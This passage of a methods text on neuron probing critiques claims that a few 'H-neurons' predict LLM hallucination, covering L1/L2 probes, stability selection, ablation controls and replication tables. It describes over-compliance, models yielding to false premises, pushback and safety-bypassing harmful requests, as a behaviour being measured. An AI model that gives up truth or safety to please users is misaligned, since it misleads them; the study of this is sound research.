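The researcher uses one part of the data to rank the neurons, a second to train probes and a third to measure accuracy. For each set size, such as 1, 2, 4 or 8 neurons, they train a new probe on the top-ranked neurons and one on each of about 30 random sets of the same size from the same layers. They retune λ for every probe.

The table gives the R² of these probes on the toy layers, averaged over all possible random sets.

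| Layer | Best 1 | Random 1 | Best 9 | Random 9 | Random 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone carrier | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Carrier and 99 noisy neurons | 1 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Ten copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 99 noisy neurons | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

If accuracy levels off after a few selected neurons and random sets of the same size do much worse, the selected neurons are sufficient and most other sets of that size are not. If random sets do equally well at every size, the feature is encoded redundantly when one neuron is enough, and it is distributed when accuracy keeps rising as neurons are added.

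The carrier's advantage over random sets almost disappears by 50 neurons, so a researcher who compared only sets of that size would miss it. The average for random sets can also hide two distinct groups. In the lone carrier's layer, half of the random sets of 50 contain the carrier and have an R² of 1, and the rest have an R² of 0, so the spread is worth plotting as well as the average.

A slow rise in accuracy can also come from a poor ranking, which can make a localized feature look distributed. Repeating the test with a second ranking, such as the probe-free one, helps rule this out. The opposite error, making a distributed feature look localized, is likely if the researcher ranks neurons and measures accuracy on the same examples. If 348,160 neurons each guessed a yes-or-no label at random, the best would be right on about 73 of 100 examples.

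### Test 2: the same analysis under several penalties

The researcher next trains unregularized probes, along with L1, L2 and elastic-net probes over a range of λ, and discards those that are clearly less accurate than the best. The researcher then compares the effective number of neurons each remaining probe uses and how much their top neurons overlap.

The effective numbers for the toy layers are below. The elastic net gives the same values as L2 in all four layers when its λ₂ equals L2's λ. Its L1 term has the same slope for every neuron with a positive weight, so it shrinks the total weight without changing each neuron's share.

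| Layer | L1 | L2, λ = 0.01 | L2, λ = 1 | No penalty, fully trained from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone carrier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carrier and 99 noisy neurons | 1 | 3.9 | 99 | 1 |
| Ten copies | 1 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 noisy neurons | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

A neuron count that stays the same under every penalty is good evidence about the layer. If the count changes from 1 to 99 while accuracy hardly changes, the penalty determines the count. With limited data, an L1 probe would drop some of the 99 noisy neurons by chance, so the count in the last row would vary too.

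The overlap between top neurons helps tell apart the two layers whose numbers vary. The L2 probe always ranks the exact carrier first, so its top neuron matches the L1 probe's. With ten near-copies, the two probes' top neurons may well differ. Step D3 of the protocol is a short version of this comparison that uses one L1 and one L2 probe. It can raise a false alarm if the activations are not standardized.

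Jaccard overlap is hard to interpret when the sets differ in size. Blicharz and Grunwald compared the neurons their L1 probe selected with those that, taken one at a time, best separated human from AI-written text. For text from GPT-4, the Jaccard overlap was only 0.13, and they conclude that the two methods select largely different neurons. But the L1 probe selected about 74 neurons and the other method selected 491, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.15. An overlap of 0.13 implies that about 64 of the L1 probe's 74 neurons were also in the larger set. For GPT-2, the methods did disagree, since each selected about 85 neurons and they shared only about 15. Comparing equal numbers of top neurons, as D3 does, avoids this problem.

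### Test 3: correlation with unselected neurons

Step D1 checks whether any neurons outside the selected set are near-copies of those in it, because an L1 probe selects among near-copies almost arbitrarily. If there are none, the selected neurons have no obvious one-for-one substitutes.

The 0.7 threshold gives the wrong result in two of the toy layers. The exact carrier has a correlation of 0.71 with each noisy neuron, so the test flags it even though no other neuron comes close to replacing it. A correlation of that size means that one neuron explains only about half of the other's variance. In the layer of 99 noisy neurons, all the correlations are 0.5, so a set of nine would pass even though any other nine would predict equally well.

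A combination of other neurons may also be able to replace a selected neuron even when no single neuron can. For example, the 99 noisy neurons together explain 99 percent of the carrier's variance. To detect this, one can regress each selected neuron on all the unselected ones and measure the fit on held-out data.

Two neurons that both track the label closely will be correlated even if they have nothing else in common. If each has a correlation of 0.84 with the label, that alone gives them a correlation of about 0.7 with each other. Computing correlations separately within each class removes this effect. Neurons that remain highly correlated are near-copies, and a probe gains little from using both. If the correlation disappears, each neuron may be a separate measurement of the property, and combining them improves accuracy.

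Chance can also produce high correlations when there are few examples and many neurons. With 30 examples and normally distributed activations, about six of 348,160 unrelated neurons would pass a correlation threshold of 0.7. A few hundred examples prevent this, unless a neuron is active on only a handful of them.

### Test 4: refitting on resampled data

If the selected neurons change when the researcher replaces some of the training examples, the selection is weak support for naming particular neurons. Step D2 measures this with the average Jaccard overlap between bootstrap refits. The threshold of 0.7 is stricter for small sets, since two sets of ten neurons must share at least nine to reach it, while two sets of four must be identical.

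#### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, give a procedure that judges each variable separately. Applied to an L1 probe, it works as follows:

1. Draw half of the examples at random, without replacement.
2. Fit the probe and record which neurons have nonzero weights.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the neurons that the probe selected in at least a set share of the fits, usually between 60 and 90 percent.

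One can also repeat the procedure at several values of λ and use each neuron's highest selection rate. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that results depend little on the cutoff or the range of λ. They also prove a limit on errors. If the probe selects q of p neurons on average and the cutoff is π, the expected number of falsely selected neurons is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p).

With BERT's 768 coordinates and a cutoff of 0.9, a probe that selects 24 neurons per fit would make at most about one false selection. If the probe is fit at several values of λ, q includes every neuron selected at any of them. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) proposes drawing the subsamples in pairs, with no examples shared between the two subsamples in a pair, and shows that the limit then holds for any number of pairs.

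The proof assumes that every irrelevant neuron is equally likely to be selected. In a network, an irrelevant neuron is more likely to be selected if it correlates with relevant ones. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data may violate the assumption, but the limit held up well in their experiments.

They also took a dataset with 115 samples and 4,088 genes and shuffled the values of all but six genes across samples. This made the shuffled genes irrelevant but preserved the correlations between them. An ordinary lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six real genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones. Shuffling most of a layer's neurons in the same way would show how many false selections a probing procedure makes.

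A variant called the randomized lasso also changes each variable's penalty at random in every fit. It distinguished all six real genes from the shuffled ones, and it can succeed where the irrepresentable condition fails. In the earlier example with a target of x₁ + x₂ and a third, mixed neuron, an ordinary L1 probe with a small λ selects all three neurons every time. If each neuron's penalty is doubled with probability one half, the probe still selects the two relevant neurons in every fit, but it selects the mixed one in only five of eight fits, so a selection-frequency cutoff of 0.9 removes it.

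#### When stability misleads

Stability selection can miss a signal that many neurons share. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) prove that, in a simple case with two nearly identical variables, the lasso tends to select only one and is equally likely to select either. With ten such variables, each would be selected in about a tenth of the fits, so none would reach the cutoff for selection, though each predicts the target well. In a simulation with ten nearly identical variables, many variables with much weaker signals were selected more often.

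Faletto and Bien instead group correlated variables into clusters and count how often the lasso selects at least one member of each cluster. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had suggested a similar count for related variables. For a probe, such a count would support a claim about a group of interchangeable neurons, not about any one of them. The result also depends on how the researcher forms the groups.

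A perfectly stable selection may still not be unique. With ten exact copies of a neuron, coordinate descent selects the first one in the file every time, which gives a Jaccard overlap of 1. A copy that is slightly less noisy than the others will also be selected every time if there is enough data.

Blicharz and Grunwald tested many settings and found that the overlap also depends on the penalty and the number of examples. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap for detecting GPT-2's text, with the average number of selected neurons in brackets.

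| Examples | Strong L1 penalty | 5 times weaker | 50 times weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) | 0.13 (64) |
| 2,000 | 1.00 (0) | 0.46 (20) | 0.24 (204) |
| 7,500 | 0.93 (14) | 0.68 (103) | 0.49 (505) |

Four of the nine settings pass the 0.7 threshold, but the probe selected no neurons in three of them. On the same data, the overlap is 0.93 or 0.49 depending on the penalty. Researchers should therefore report the overlap for several values of λ, along with the size of the sets.

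Overlap is also higher when the training samples share more examples. Blicharz and Grunwald could not draw more than one sample of 10,000, so two samples of 7,500 probably shared most of their examples. This may explain part of the rise in overlap with sample size. Training on two halves of a dataset that share no examples is a stricter test.

### Test 5: removing the selected set and refitting

The most direct test of uniqueness is to remove the selected neurons from the data and train a new probe on the rest, tuning λ again and selecting the best neurons from those that remain. The researcher then compares accuracy before and after removal, both for the best set of the same size and for all available neurons together.

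The results for removing the top-ranked neuron from each toy layer are below. The values are R² before and after removal.

| Layer | Best single neuron | All neurons | Kind of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone carrier | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | localized |
| Carrier and 99 noisy neurons | 1 → 0.50 | 1 → 0.99 | localized, with a distributed backup |
| Ten copies | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | redundant |
| 99 noisy neurons | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.99 → 0.99 | distributed |

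The comparison at equal size shows that no other single neuron can replace the exact carrier, but removing the carrier from the full layer lowers the score by only one percentage point. A researcher who checked only the full layer would conclude that the carrier was no more important than other neurons. Both comparisons are necessary because a large layer nearly always has enough weak signals to make up for the loss of a few neurons.

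Setting the neurons to their average values without retraining is not a substitute, because the result depends on how the original probe spread its weight. When Blicharz and Grunwald did this, their L2 probe's accuracy fell by at most 0.11 points for five of the six text generators. For the sixth, from Cohere, it fell by 1.06 points, which they interpret as partial localization.

#### Repeated removal

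To find every neuron with information about a property, a researcher can repeat the removal many times. Li, Long and colleagues (2012) did this with voxels in *A Sparse Representation-Based Algorithm for Pattern Localization in Brain Imaging Data Analysis*. In each round, they fitted a sparse model, removed the voxels with the largest weights and trained a classifier on the rest. They stopped when the classifier did no better than chance. Later rounds reveal voxels that the sparse model left out earlier because they were correlated with selected ones.

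Later rounds of removal increasingly select noise because fewer useful voxels remain. Li and colleagues therefore ran the whole procedure 100 more times with shuffled labels and kept only voxels selected more often than expected from the shuffled runs. In a simulation where 50 of 300 variables carried information, their method classified at least 99.7 percent of variables correctly as belonging or not belonging to each of two patterns. With a linear support vector machine, which gives nonzero weight to most variables, it still classified at least 97.7 percent correctly, so the choice between a sparse and a dense model mattered little when removal was repeated.

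Repeated removal can also produce a widespread map with an ordinary L1 penalty. In *Iterated LASSO reveals highly distributed and variable representations*, Li, Colón and colleagues (2025) applied this method to brain scans of eight people looking at faces, places and objects. They found signals in about 8 percent of voxels, many outside the areas usually associated with object recognition. The classifier was 98 percent accurate on new images. In a similar experiment, Cox and Rogers had obtained a much more localized map from a single L1 fit.

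The number of rounds before accuracy reaches chance does not measure how distributed a code is. Removing ten copies one at a time takes ten rounds, and removing 99 noisy neurons nine at a time takes eleven. The accuracy of a small set within each round distinguishes the two cases, so this test needs the results of the first test.

### Test 6: other datasets and models

A neuron that carries a property should be useful on more than one dataset. To test this, the researcher repeats the whole selection on each dataset and compares the sets of selected neurons, as in step D5. Comparing the sets between models makes sense only if the models' neurons correspond, for example because one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

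Cavus and colleagues assess overlap with a hypergeometric test, which gives the probability that two random sets would share at least as many neurons as observed. When the sets are small and the pool is large, even one shared neuron counts as highly significant, because two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons would share a neuron about 3 times in 10,000. But neurons with large values can also produce overlap, whatever the label.

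Shuffled labels give a fairer baseline because they remove the advantage of units that the method favours regardless of the label. Cox and Rogers counted how often L1 selection picked each unit across ten networks, then repeated the process 1,000 times with shuffled labels. They counted a unit as reliably selected only if its total with the real labels was higher than in nearly all of the shuffled runs.

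An L1 probe may pick different members of the same correlated group on two datasets, so low overlap between the selected neurons does not show that the datasets rely on different information. Testing whether neurons selected on one dataset also work on another helps check this. In Blicharz and Grunwald's study, the neurons selected for different text generators had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.07. Yet when they selected 91 to 125 neurons using four families of generators, a probe trained on those neurons was 76 to 94 percent accurate on text from a fifth family, compared with 89 to 99.7 percent for a probe on all the neurons. They did not test random sets of the same size, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy depends on which neurons were selected.

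### Test 7: interventions with stricter controls

In step D4, the researcher tests whether the network uses the selected neurons by multiplying their activations by 0 to switch them off, or by 2 to amplify them, and measuring the effect on the network's output. The researcher then does the same to an equal number of random neurons in each layer.

Cavus and colleagues assess the effect with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where switching the neurons off changed whether the answer was correct, and checks whether more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A significant result shows that the intervention had an effect, but not that the effect was larger than that of switching off random neurons. Showing that requires switching off many random sets of neurons and counting how often the effect is at least as large.

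Random neurons are a weak control because many MLP units are close to zero on most inputs, and switching them off changes very little. Almost any set of active neurons could have a larger effect. Controls should match the selected neurons in typical activation and in contribution to the layer's output.

A stricter control uses unselected neurons that are highly correlated with the selected ones. Cavus and colleagues propose this but leave it for future work. One way to run it is to replace each selected neuron with its most correlated unselected neighbour in the same layer, then compare the effects of three interventions:

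| Selected neurons | Correlated neighbours | Both together | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| large effect | little effect | about the same as selected alone | the network uses the selected neurons in particular |
| large effect | large effect | larger still | the network uses the whole group |
| little effect | little effect | large effect | each set can compensate for the other |
| little effect | little effect | little effect | the network may not use either set |

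The third row shows why intervening on only the selected neurons can wrongly suggest that the network does not use them. Comparing a selected neuron with a neighbour is fair only if the two interventions change the layer's output by similar amounts. Otherwise the neighbour may have less effect only because its outgoing weights are smaller.

Even a large effect may reflect general damage to the network. If switching off "hallucination neurons" makes answers less accurate, the model may have become worse at everything. Cavus and colleagues call checking for this the most important follow-up to their own interventions. Measuring performance on unrelated tasks after switching off these neurons, and after switching off the control neurons, would help show whether the effect is specific.

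### An untrained network as a baseline

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, suggest further tests for a different question. They point out that a linear probe can read almost any smoothly varying property from a wide enough network with random weights, so high accuracy is weak evidence that training produced a representation of the property.

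An untrained copy of the network can serve as a baseline for a probe, but the penalty affects the comparison. In the image model DINOv3, probes for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes had an average R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 in the untrained copy. Both used the same fixed L2 penalty, which was effectively stronger on the untrained network because its activations varied less. When the penalty strength λ was tuned by cross-validation, the untrained network reached 0.66, and the trained network's R² was about 1.4 times as high instead of 2.7 times. Researchers who use this baseline should tune λ separately for each network.

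Their other main measure, reverse predictivity, is the share of the layer's variance explained by predicting the activations from the property. DINOv3 scored 0.18 and its untrained copy 0.02, so training had made the positions a larger part of the representation. But the score does not indicate how many neurons encode the property. The toy layer with the exact carrier and the layer with only noisy neurons both score about 0.50, while the lone carrier, the most localized of the four codes, scores 0.01.

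## A worked case: hallucination neurons

In December 2025, Cheng Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1 percent of a language model's neurons can predict when the model will hallucinate, or give a fluent but false answer. They named these H-neurons and linked them to over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user even when doing so compromises truth or safety. H-neurons are MLP neurons, not coordinates of the hidden state. Several groups have since repeated parts of the work, so the claim can be checked against each meaning of "localized".

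### From trivia answers to a list of neurons

Gao and colleagues asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a set of short-answer general-knowledge questions, and sampled ten responses per question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly all ten times, excluding those where it declined to answer. GPT-4o then marked the tokens in each response that stated the answer, such as a name.

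The next step was to measure how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output. A neuron with activation a adds the vector aw to that output, where w is the neuron's fixed vector of outgoing weights. Its contribution score is the length of this vector divided by the length of the layer's whole output, h:

c = |a| ‖w‖ / ‖h‖.

If a is −2, w has length 0.5 and h has length 10, the score is 0.1. The sign of the activation does not matter.

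Each response gave two training rows of average scores, one for the answer tokens and one for all the others, for a total of 4,000 rows. The probe was trained to separate the 1,000 rows for false answers from the other 3,000, to avoid selecting neurons that respond to any answer, true or false, or to the wording around it. The H-neurons are those with positive weights in this probe.

Gao and colleagues chose an L1 penalty because they hypothesized that a sparse subset of neurons drives hallucinations. They set the penalty's strength, λ, with a grid search over C = 1/λ. They chose the value that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons switched off.

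### How much the method decided in advance

A lasso cannot select more neurons than it has training rows, so no L1 probe on these data could have selected more than 4,000. The table shows how this limit applies to the smallest Gemma model and the largest Llama model in the study.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers × neurons per layer | 34 × 10,240 | 80 × 28,672 |
| Total MLP neurons | 348,160 | 2,293,760 |
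| Upper limit for an L1 probe | 1.15% | 0.17% |
| Upper limit if half the weights are positive | 0.57% | 0.09% |

In the 70B model, even if the probe used as many neurons as the lasso allows and half of the weights were positive, the reported set would contain fewer than 0.1 percent of the neurons. The headline figure is therefore almost guaranteed for that model. The limit is much looser for Gemma 3 4B. In every model, though, the reported set is far smaller than the limit, so the number of rows does not explain its size.

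The penalty strength and the scale of the scores matter more. When all weights are zero, a logistic probe gives each of the 4,000 rows a probability of 1/4. The slope of its summed loss with respect to one neuron's weight is then 750 times the difference between the neuron's average score on false answers and its average on the other rows. At C = 1, the first neuron to receive weight must have a difference of more than 1/750, or about 0.0013. If the 10,240 neurons in a Gemma layer all contributed equally and in perpendicular directions, each would have a score of about 0.01. The average score of such a neuron would have to be about 13 percent higher on false answers, compared with 1.3 percent for a neuron with a score of 0.1.

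This calculation assumes raw scores, and the description of the method does not mention standardizing them. After standardization, a difference of 0.0013 standard deviations would be enough, and C = 1 would be a very weak penalty. The choice of C is as arbitrary as the choice of scale. The default in *hprobes*, a software package whose developer co-wrote the later re-examination, is 0.01, a penalty 100 times as strong as the one used in the re-examination.

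The search over C also favours small sets of neurons. Suppose one value of C selects 30 neurons, and the probe is 77 percent accurate. With those neurons off, the model answers 60 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly. A larger C selects 3,000 neurons and raises the probe's accuracy to 79 percent, but switching them off lowers the TriviaQA score to 50 percent. The search adds the two percentages, so it picks the 30 neurons, with a total of 137, over the 3,000, with a total of 129, even though the probe is less accurate. This makes sense for intervening without damaging the model, but it does not measure how many neurons carry information about hallucination.

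The documentation for the original code, thunlp's *H-Neurons*, recommends L1 for finding a sparse set of neurons and L2 for anyone who only needs a detector, because L2 typically improves accuracy by 1 to 3 percent. This gives no sign that a sparse probe fits the data better than a dense one. The L1 penalty concentrates the probe's weight on a few neurons, so the 0.1 percent figure is not evidence that the model itself concentrates the signal.

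### Detection with a few neurons

The evidence for sufficiency is better. Gao and colleagues tested their probes on a single sampled response per question, which is harder than the consistent responses used in training. They also used questions from two other sources, NQ-Open (general questions from web searches) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). In Gemma 3 4B, probes on the selected neurons were more accurate than probes on random ones by 14.9 points on TriviaQA, 11.0 on NQ-Open and 15.0 on BioASQ. But on questions about fabricated things, probes on the neurons selected in Llama 3.1 8B did worse than probes on random ones.

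Cavus and colleagues repeated the procedure in September 2026 on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They used C = 1 and counted every neuron with a nonzero weight, positive or negative. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Model | Dataset | Neurons selected | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 0.712 |
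| Gemma 3 4B | BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 0.916 |
| Gemma 3 4B | NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 0.629 |
| MedGemma 4B | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.735 | 0.658 |
| MedGemma 4B | BioASQ | 7 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| MedGemma 4B | NQ-Open | 2 | 0.612 | 0.532 |

Nine or fewer neurons can therefore detect wrong answers fairly well on TriviaQA and very well on BioASQ, but poorly on NQ-Open. A difference in labeling may have made the task easier. Gao and colleagues excluded refusals from the wrong answers, whereas Cavus and colleagues counted them as incorrect. A question that the model declined to answer ten times would then count as a hallucination, so a probe could score well partly by recognizing refusals.

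Cavus and colleagues also write that their results exceed the original "gaps" on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the two studies define the gap differently. The original gap is the accuracy of selected neurons minus that of random neurons, while the new one is the AUC minus 0.5, the value for guessing. On TriviaQA, the new gap is 0.311 and the original is 0.149. The new probe's balanced accuracy was 71.2 percent, so its gap by the original definition would reach 14.9 points only if random neurons scored 56.3 percent or less, and Cavus and colleagues do not report that score. They also describe the original figures as coming from a different model family, although the numbers match those for Gemma 3 4B.

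#### Transfer to other questions

A probe trained on one dataset usually kept some of its ability on another. These AUCs are for Gemma 3 4B and come from runs that differ slightly from those above.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

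The TriviaQA probe did better on NQ-Open than the probe trained on NQ-Open. All three probes did best on BioASQ, so the high scores there may reflect its questions more than the neurons. A good AUC does not guarantee a usable detector. The BioASQ probe ranked answers on the other two datasets better than chance, but its threshold did not transfer, so its balanced accuracy on both was 50 percent, no better than guessing.

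Gao and colleagues found that their probes also performed above chance on the base models, before any instruction tuning, and they conclude that H-neurons emerge during pre-training. The result shows that these neurons already carried useful information, but they compared the probes with chance, and a probe on random neurons might transfer just as well.

Transfer is much weaker between different kinds of task. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained L1 probes on contribution scores in five models and six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and software vulnerabilities. The average AUC was 0.783 within a domain but 0.563 across domains. They infer that each domain has its own hallucination neurons.

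The tasks differ in more than subject, however. The financial task classifies the sentiment of a phrase, and the software task decides whether code is vulnerable. A model that nearly always answers "vulnerable" is wrong on nearly all safe code, so a probe can predict its errors by detecting safe code. There is no reason to expect such a probe to work on trivia. The best transfer was between law and science, at about 0.7 in each direction. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to shared logical reasoning, but both tasks are also multiple-choice. Their results do show that an H-neuron detector needs testing on the kind of question it will be used on.

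### Many other neurons would do

The re-examination gives strong reasons to doubt that the selected neurons are unique. Cavus and colleagues applied their diagnostic protocol to Gemma 3 4B, using a second TriviaQA run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Jaccard overlap between refits | Also among the top L2 neurons |
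|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a highly correlated neighbour outside the set. An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten means they share about six neurons. That is far more than chance would produce from 348,160 neurons, so the selection reflects something real. But several of the ten neurons change when the training sample changes. The L1 and L2 probes agreed on only 0 to 25 percent of their top neurons.

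The correlation result needs a baseline from random neurons to show whether the H-neurons are unusual. Every score in a layer is divided by the length of the layer's output, so when that length changes between responses, all the scores in the layer rise or fall together. This can make two neurons' scores correlate even if their activations are unrelated. In a pool this large, most neurons might correlate above 0.7 with at least one other. The disagreement between L1 and L2 could also reflect the scale of the scores, since the study does not mention standardizing them.

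The selected neurons also differed between datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three sets. Yet the NQ-Open probe reached an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ using none of the neurons the BioASQ probe selected. This is better evidence than the low overlap that the selected set isn't unique, because it shows that a different set of neurons works on the same questions.

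A few neurons did recur. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was in both the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets for Gemma, and in the BioASQ set for MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest testing it individually, but note that it may only represent a correlated group. MedGemma is a fine-tuned version of Gemma, so the recurrence does not show that unrelated models have matching neurons.

Gao and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to these findings. Their original claim, that a small set of neurons can predict hallucinations, does not require the set to be unique. But the name "H-neurons" is a problem because it suggests that these particular neurons have a special role.

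#### What random neurons can do

Experiments with random neurons support the same conclusion. *NeuroActiSep* reports a method that selects neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins to answer. When the sets contained as many neurons as the hidden state has coordinates (several thousand), random sets did slightly better than selected ones in all three models tested. The AUCs for random and selected sets were 0.829 and 0.825 in Mistral 7B, 0.753 and 0.738 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.768 and 0.753 in Llama 3 8B.

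The signal is weaker in some neurons, though. The same study included a control set of neurons whose scores varied widely but averaged nearly the same for true and false answers. These reached only 0.57 to 0.60. The information therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, but far from all of them.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, a study of medical questions, random neurons caught up with selected ones at about 300 neurons from a single layer. The study concludes that the hallucination signal is distributed and redundant. But it pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron, for instance, was wrong on 74 percent of questions in one dataset and 5 percent in another. A detector could do well just by recognizing which dataset a question came from. The study's counts make it possible to calculate the AUC of a detector that knows nothing else:

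| Model | Probe's AUC | AUC from the dataset alone |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.67 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probe predicts barely better than the question's dataset alone. Within the two largest datasets, Meditron's AUC was only 0.61 and 0.58. The format and style of a question probably affect many neurons, so the success of random sets of neurons may partly reflect how widely the models encode the type of question. The result for Llama is more convincing because the probe does much better than the dataset alone.

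None of these studies reports removing the selected neurons and refitting, the most direct test of uniqueness.

### Does the model use these neurons?

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3 while the model was answering. They measured how often the model complied with four kinds of prompt:

- questions with a false premise;
- questions accompanied by false information;
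- challenges to a correct answer, such as "Are you sure?";
- harmful requests designed to get past the model's safety training.

They report that amplifying the neurons generally made the models more compliant, and conclude that the neurons have a causal role in over-compliance. They also acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination effectively.

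General damage to the model would also affect some of these measures. The third test counts how often a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one, and a model with disrupted activations may do this because it has become less competent rather than more compliant. The method section describes no comparison with random neurons, which would help rule this out.

#### The re-examination's causal result

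Cavus and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers instead of compliance. They used 500 questions per condition and five random seeds.

| Model and dataset | Neurons off | Unchanged | Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

They conclude that the H-neurons have a statistically significant effect that random neurons from the same layers do not reproduce. The figures do not support this well. In Gemma, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and switching off random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The difference is one point, or five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, the random-neuron result differed from the unchanged model by 1.8 points, twice as much as the selected-neuron result and in the opposite direction.

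The significance test compares intervening on the selected neurons with no intervention, not with intervening on random neurons. The p-values were below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma. In MedGemma, the fall of 0.9 points is four or five questions out of 500. Even if five answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, an exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06, so the reported 0.026 may come from pooling the five seeds. If the seeds repeat the same questions, the pooled answers are not independent, and the p-value is too low.

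The direction of the effect is also a problem for the original account. If these neurons promote hallucination, switching them off should make answers more accurate, but accuracy fell. One possible reason is that the re-examination included neurons with negative weights, which are more active on correct answers. But doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy. The drop in both cases looks more like mild disruption of the model than control over hallucination.

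#### Other interventions

Vaddi and Vaddi also switched off the neurons they had selected, using 200 questions per domain in three models. The hallucination rate changed by 0.19 percentage points, which was not significant. Tripling the activations had a similarly small effect. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, changing the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference just included zero. None of the 16 comparisons between targeted changes and controls was significant, although several involved too few hallucinations to detect a modest effect.

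The most favourable result for targeted intervention concerns invented references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of contribution score to Qwen 2.5 32B, with an elastic net and stability selection. They kept neurons that the probe selected in more than 60 percent of 20 refits, which left 30 to 224 of the model's 1,769,472 neurons for each part of a reference. Their procedure is a clear improvement on a single L1 fit.

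Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3 to 82.8 percent, and switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5 to 23.7 percent. But accuracy fell by 2.0 points for year and 6.1 points for venue when the neurons for those fields were switched off. Each condition covered about 100 references, so a change of six points is only about six references. Switching off random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, a surprisingly large drop for so few of the 1.77 million neurons, which suggests that results in this setup vary a good deal.

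Amplifying the title neurons fourfold reduced accuracy to 4.7 percent on titles, zero on authors, and between 2 and 11 percent on the other three fields, so the effect was not specific to titles. The model still produced correctly structured output, so it had not broken down completely.

Together, these interventions give little reason to think that factual accuracy depends on H-neurons in particular. The later studies do not test the separate claim that H-neurons are linked to over-compliance. The natural next step would be to repeat the four compliance tests with active, closely correlated neurons as controls.

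### Do the neurons respond only to hallucination?

There is no good evidence that H-neurons are monosemantic. Gao and colleagues themselves interpret them as encoding a general tendency to produce compliant answers, of which hallucination is one result. Their training data contrast false answers with true ones and with the surrounding words, which rules out some other explanations. But the data come only from trivia responses, so they can't be used to determine what else activates the same neurons in code, fiction or conversation.

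Hallucination neurons may instead be responding to rare topics. A model's consistent errors probably concern more obscure people and places than its consistent successes do. If so, a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would predict hallucinations without helping to produce them. Comparing true and false answers about equally obscure subjects would help to test this explanation.

Hallucination may not be a single property. Chen and colleagues trained a separate L2 probe on the hidden state to detect errors in each part of a reference. The probes had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own part but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. A probe that detected invented titles was therefore almost useless for detecting invented authors, even within the same reference.

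## How to report the result

The dispute over hallucination neurons would be easier to settle if every paper had reported its probe's full settings and specified which meaning of "localized" it tested. Researchers have published advice on probing since at least 2019, when Hewitt and Liang recommended judging a probe by its selectivity as well as its accuracy. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the baselines and controls others had proposed. By then there were so many recommendations that *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) introduced a tool, Probe-Ably, to automate them.

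There is still no agreed standard for reporting probe results. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared, because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues call for community guidelines, but their only advice on probing is to follow it with interventions.

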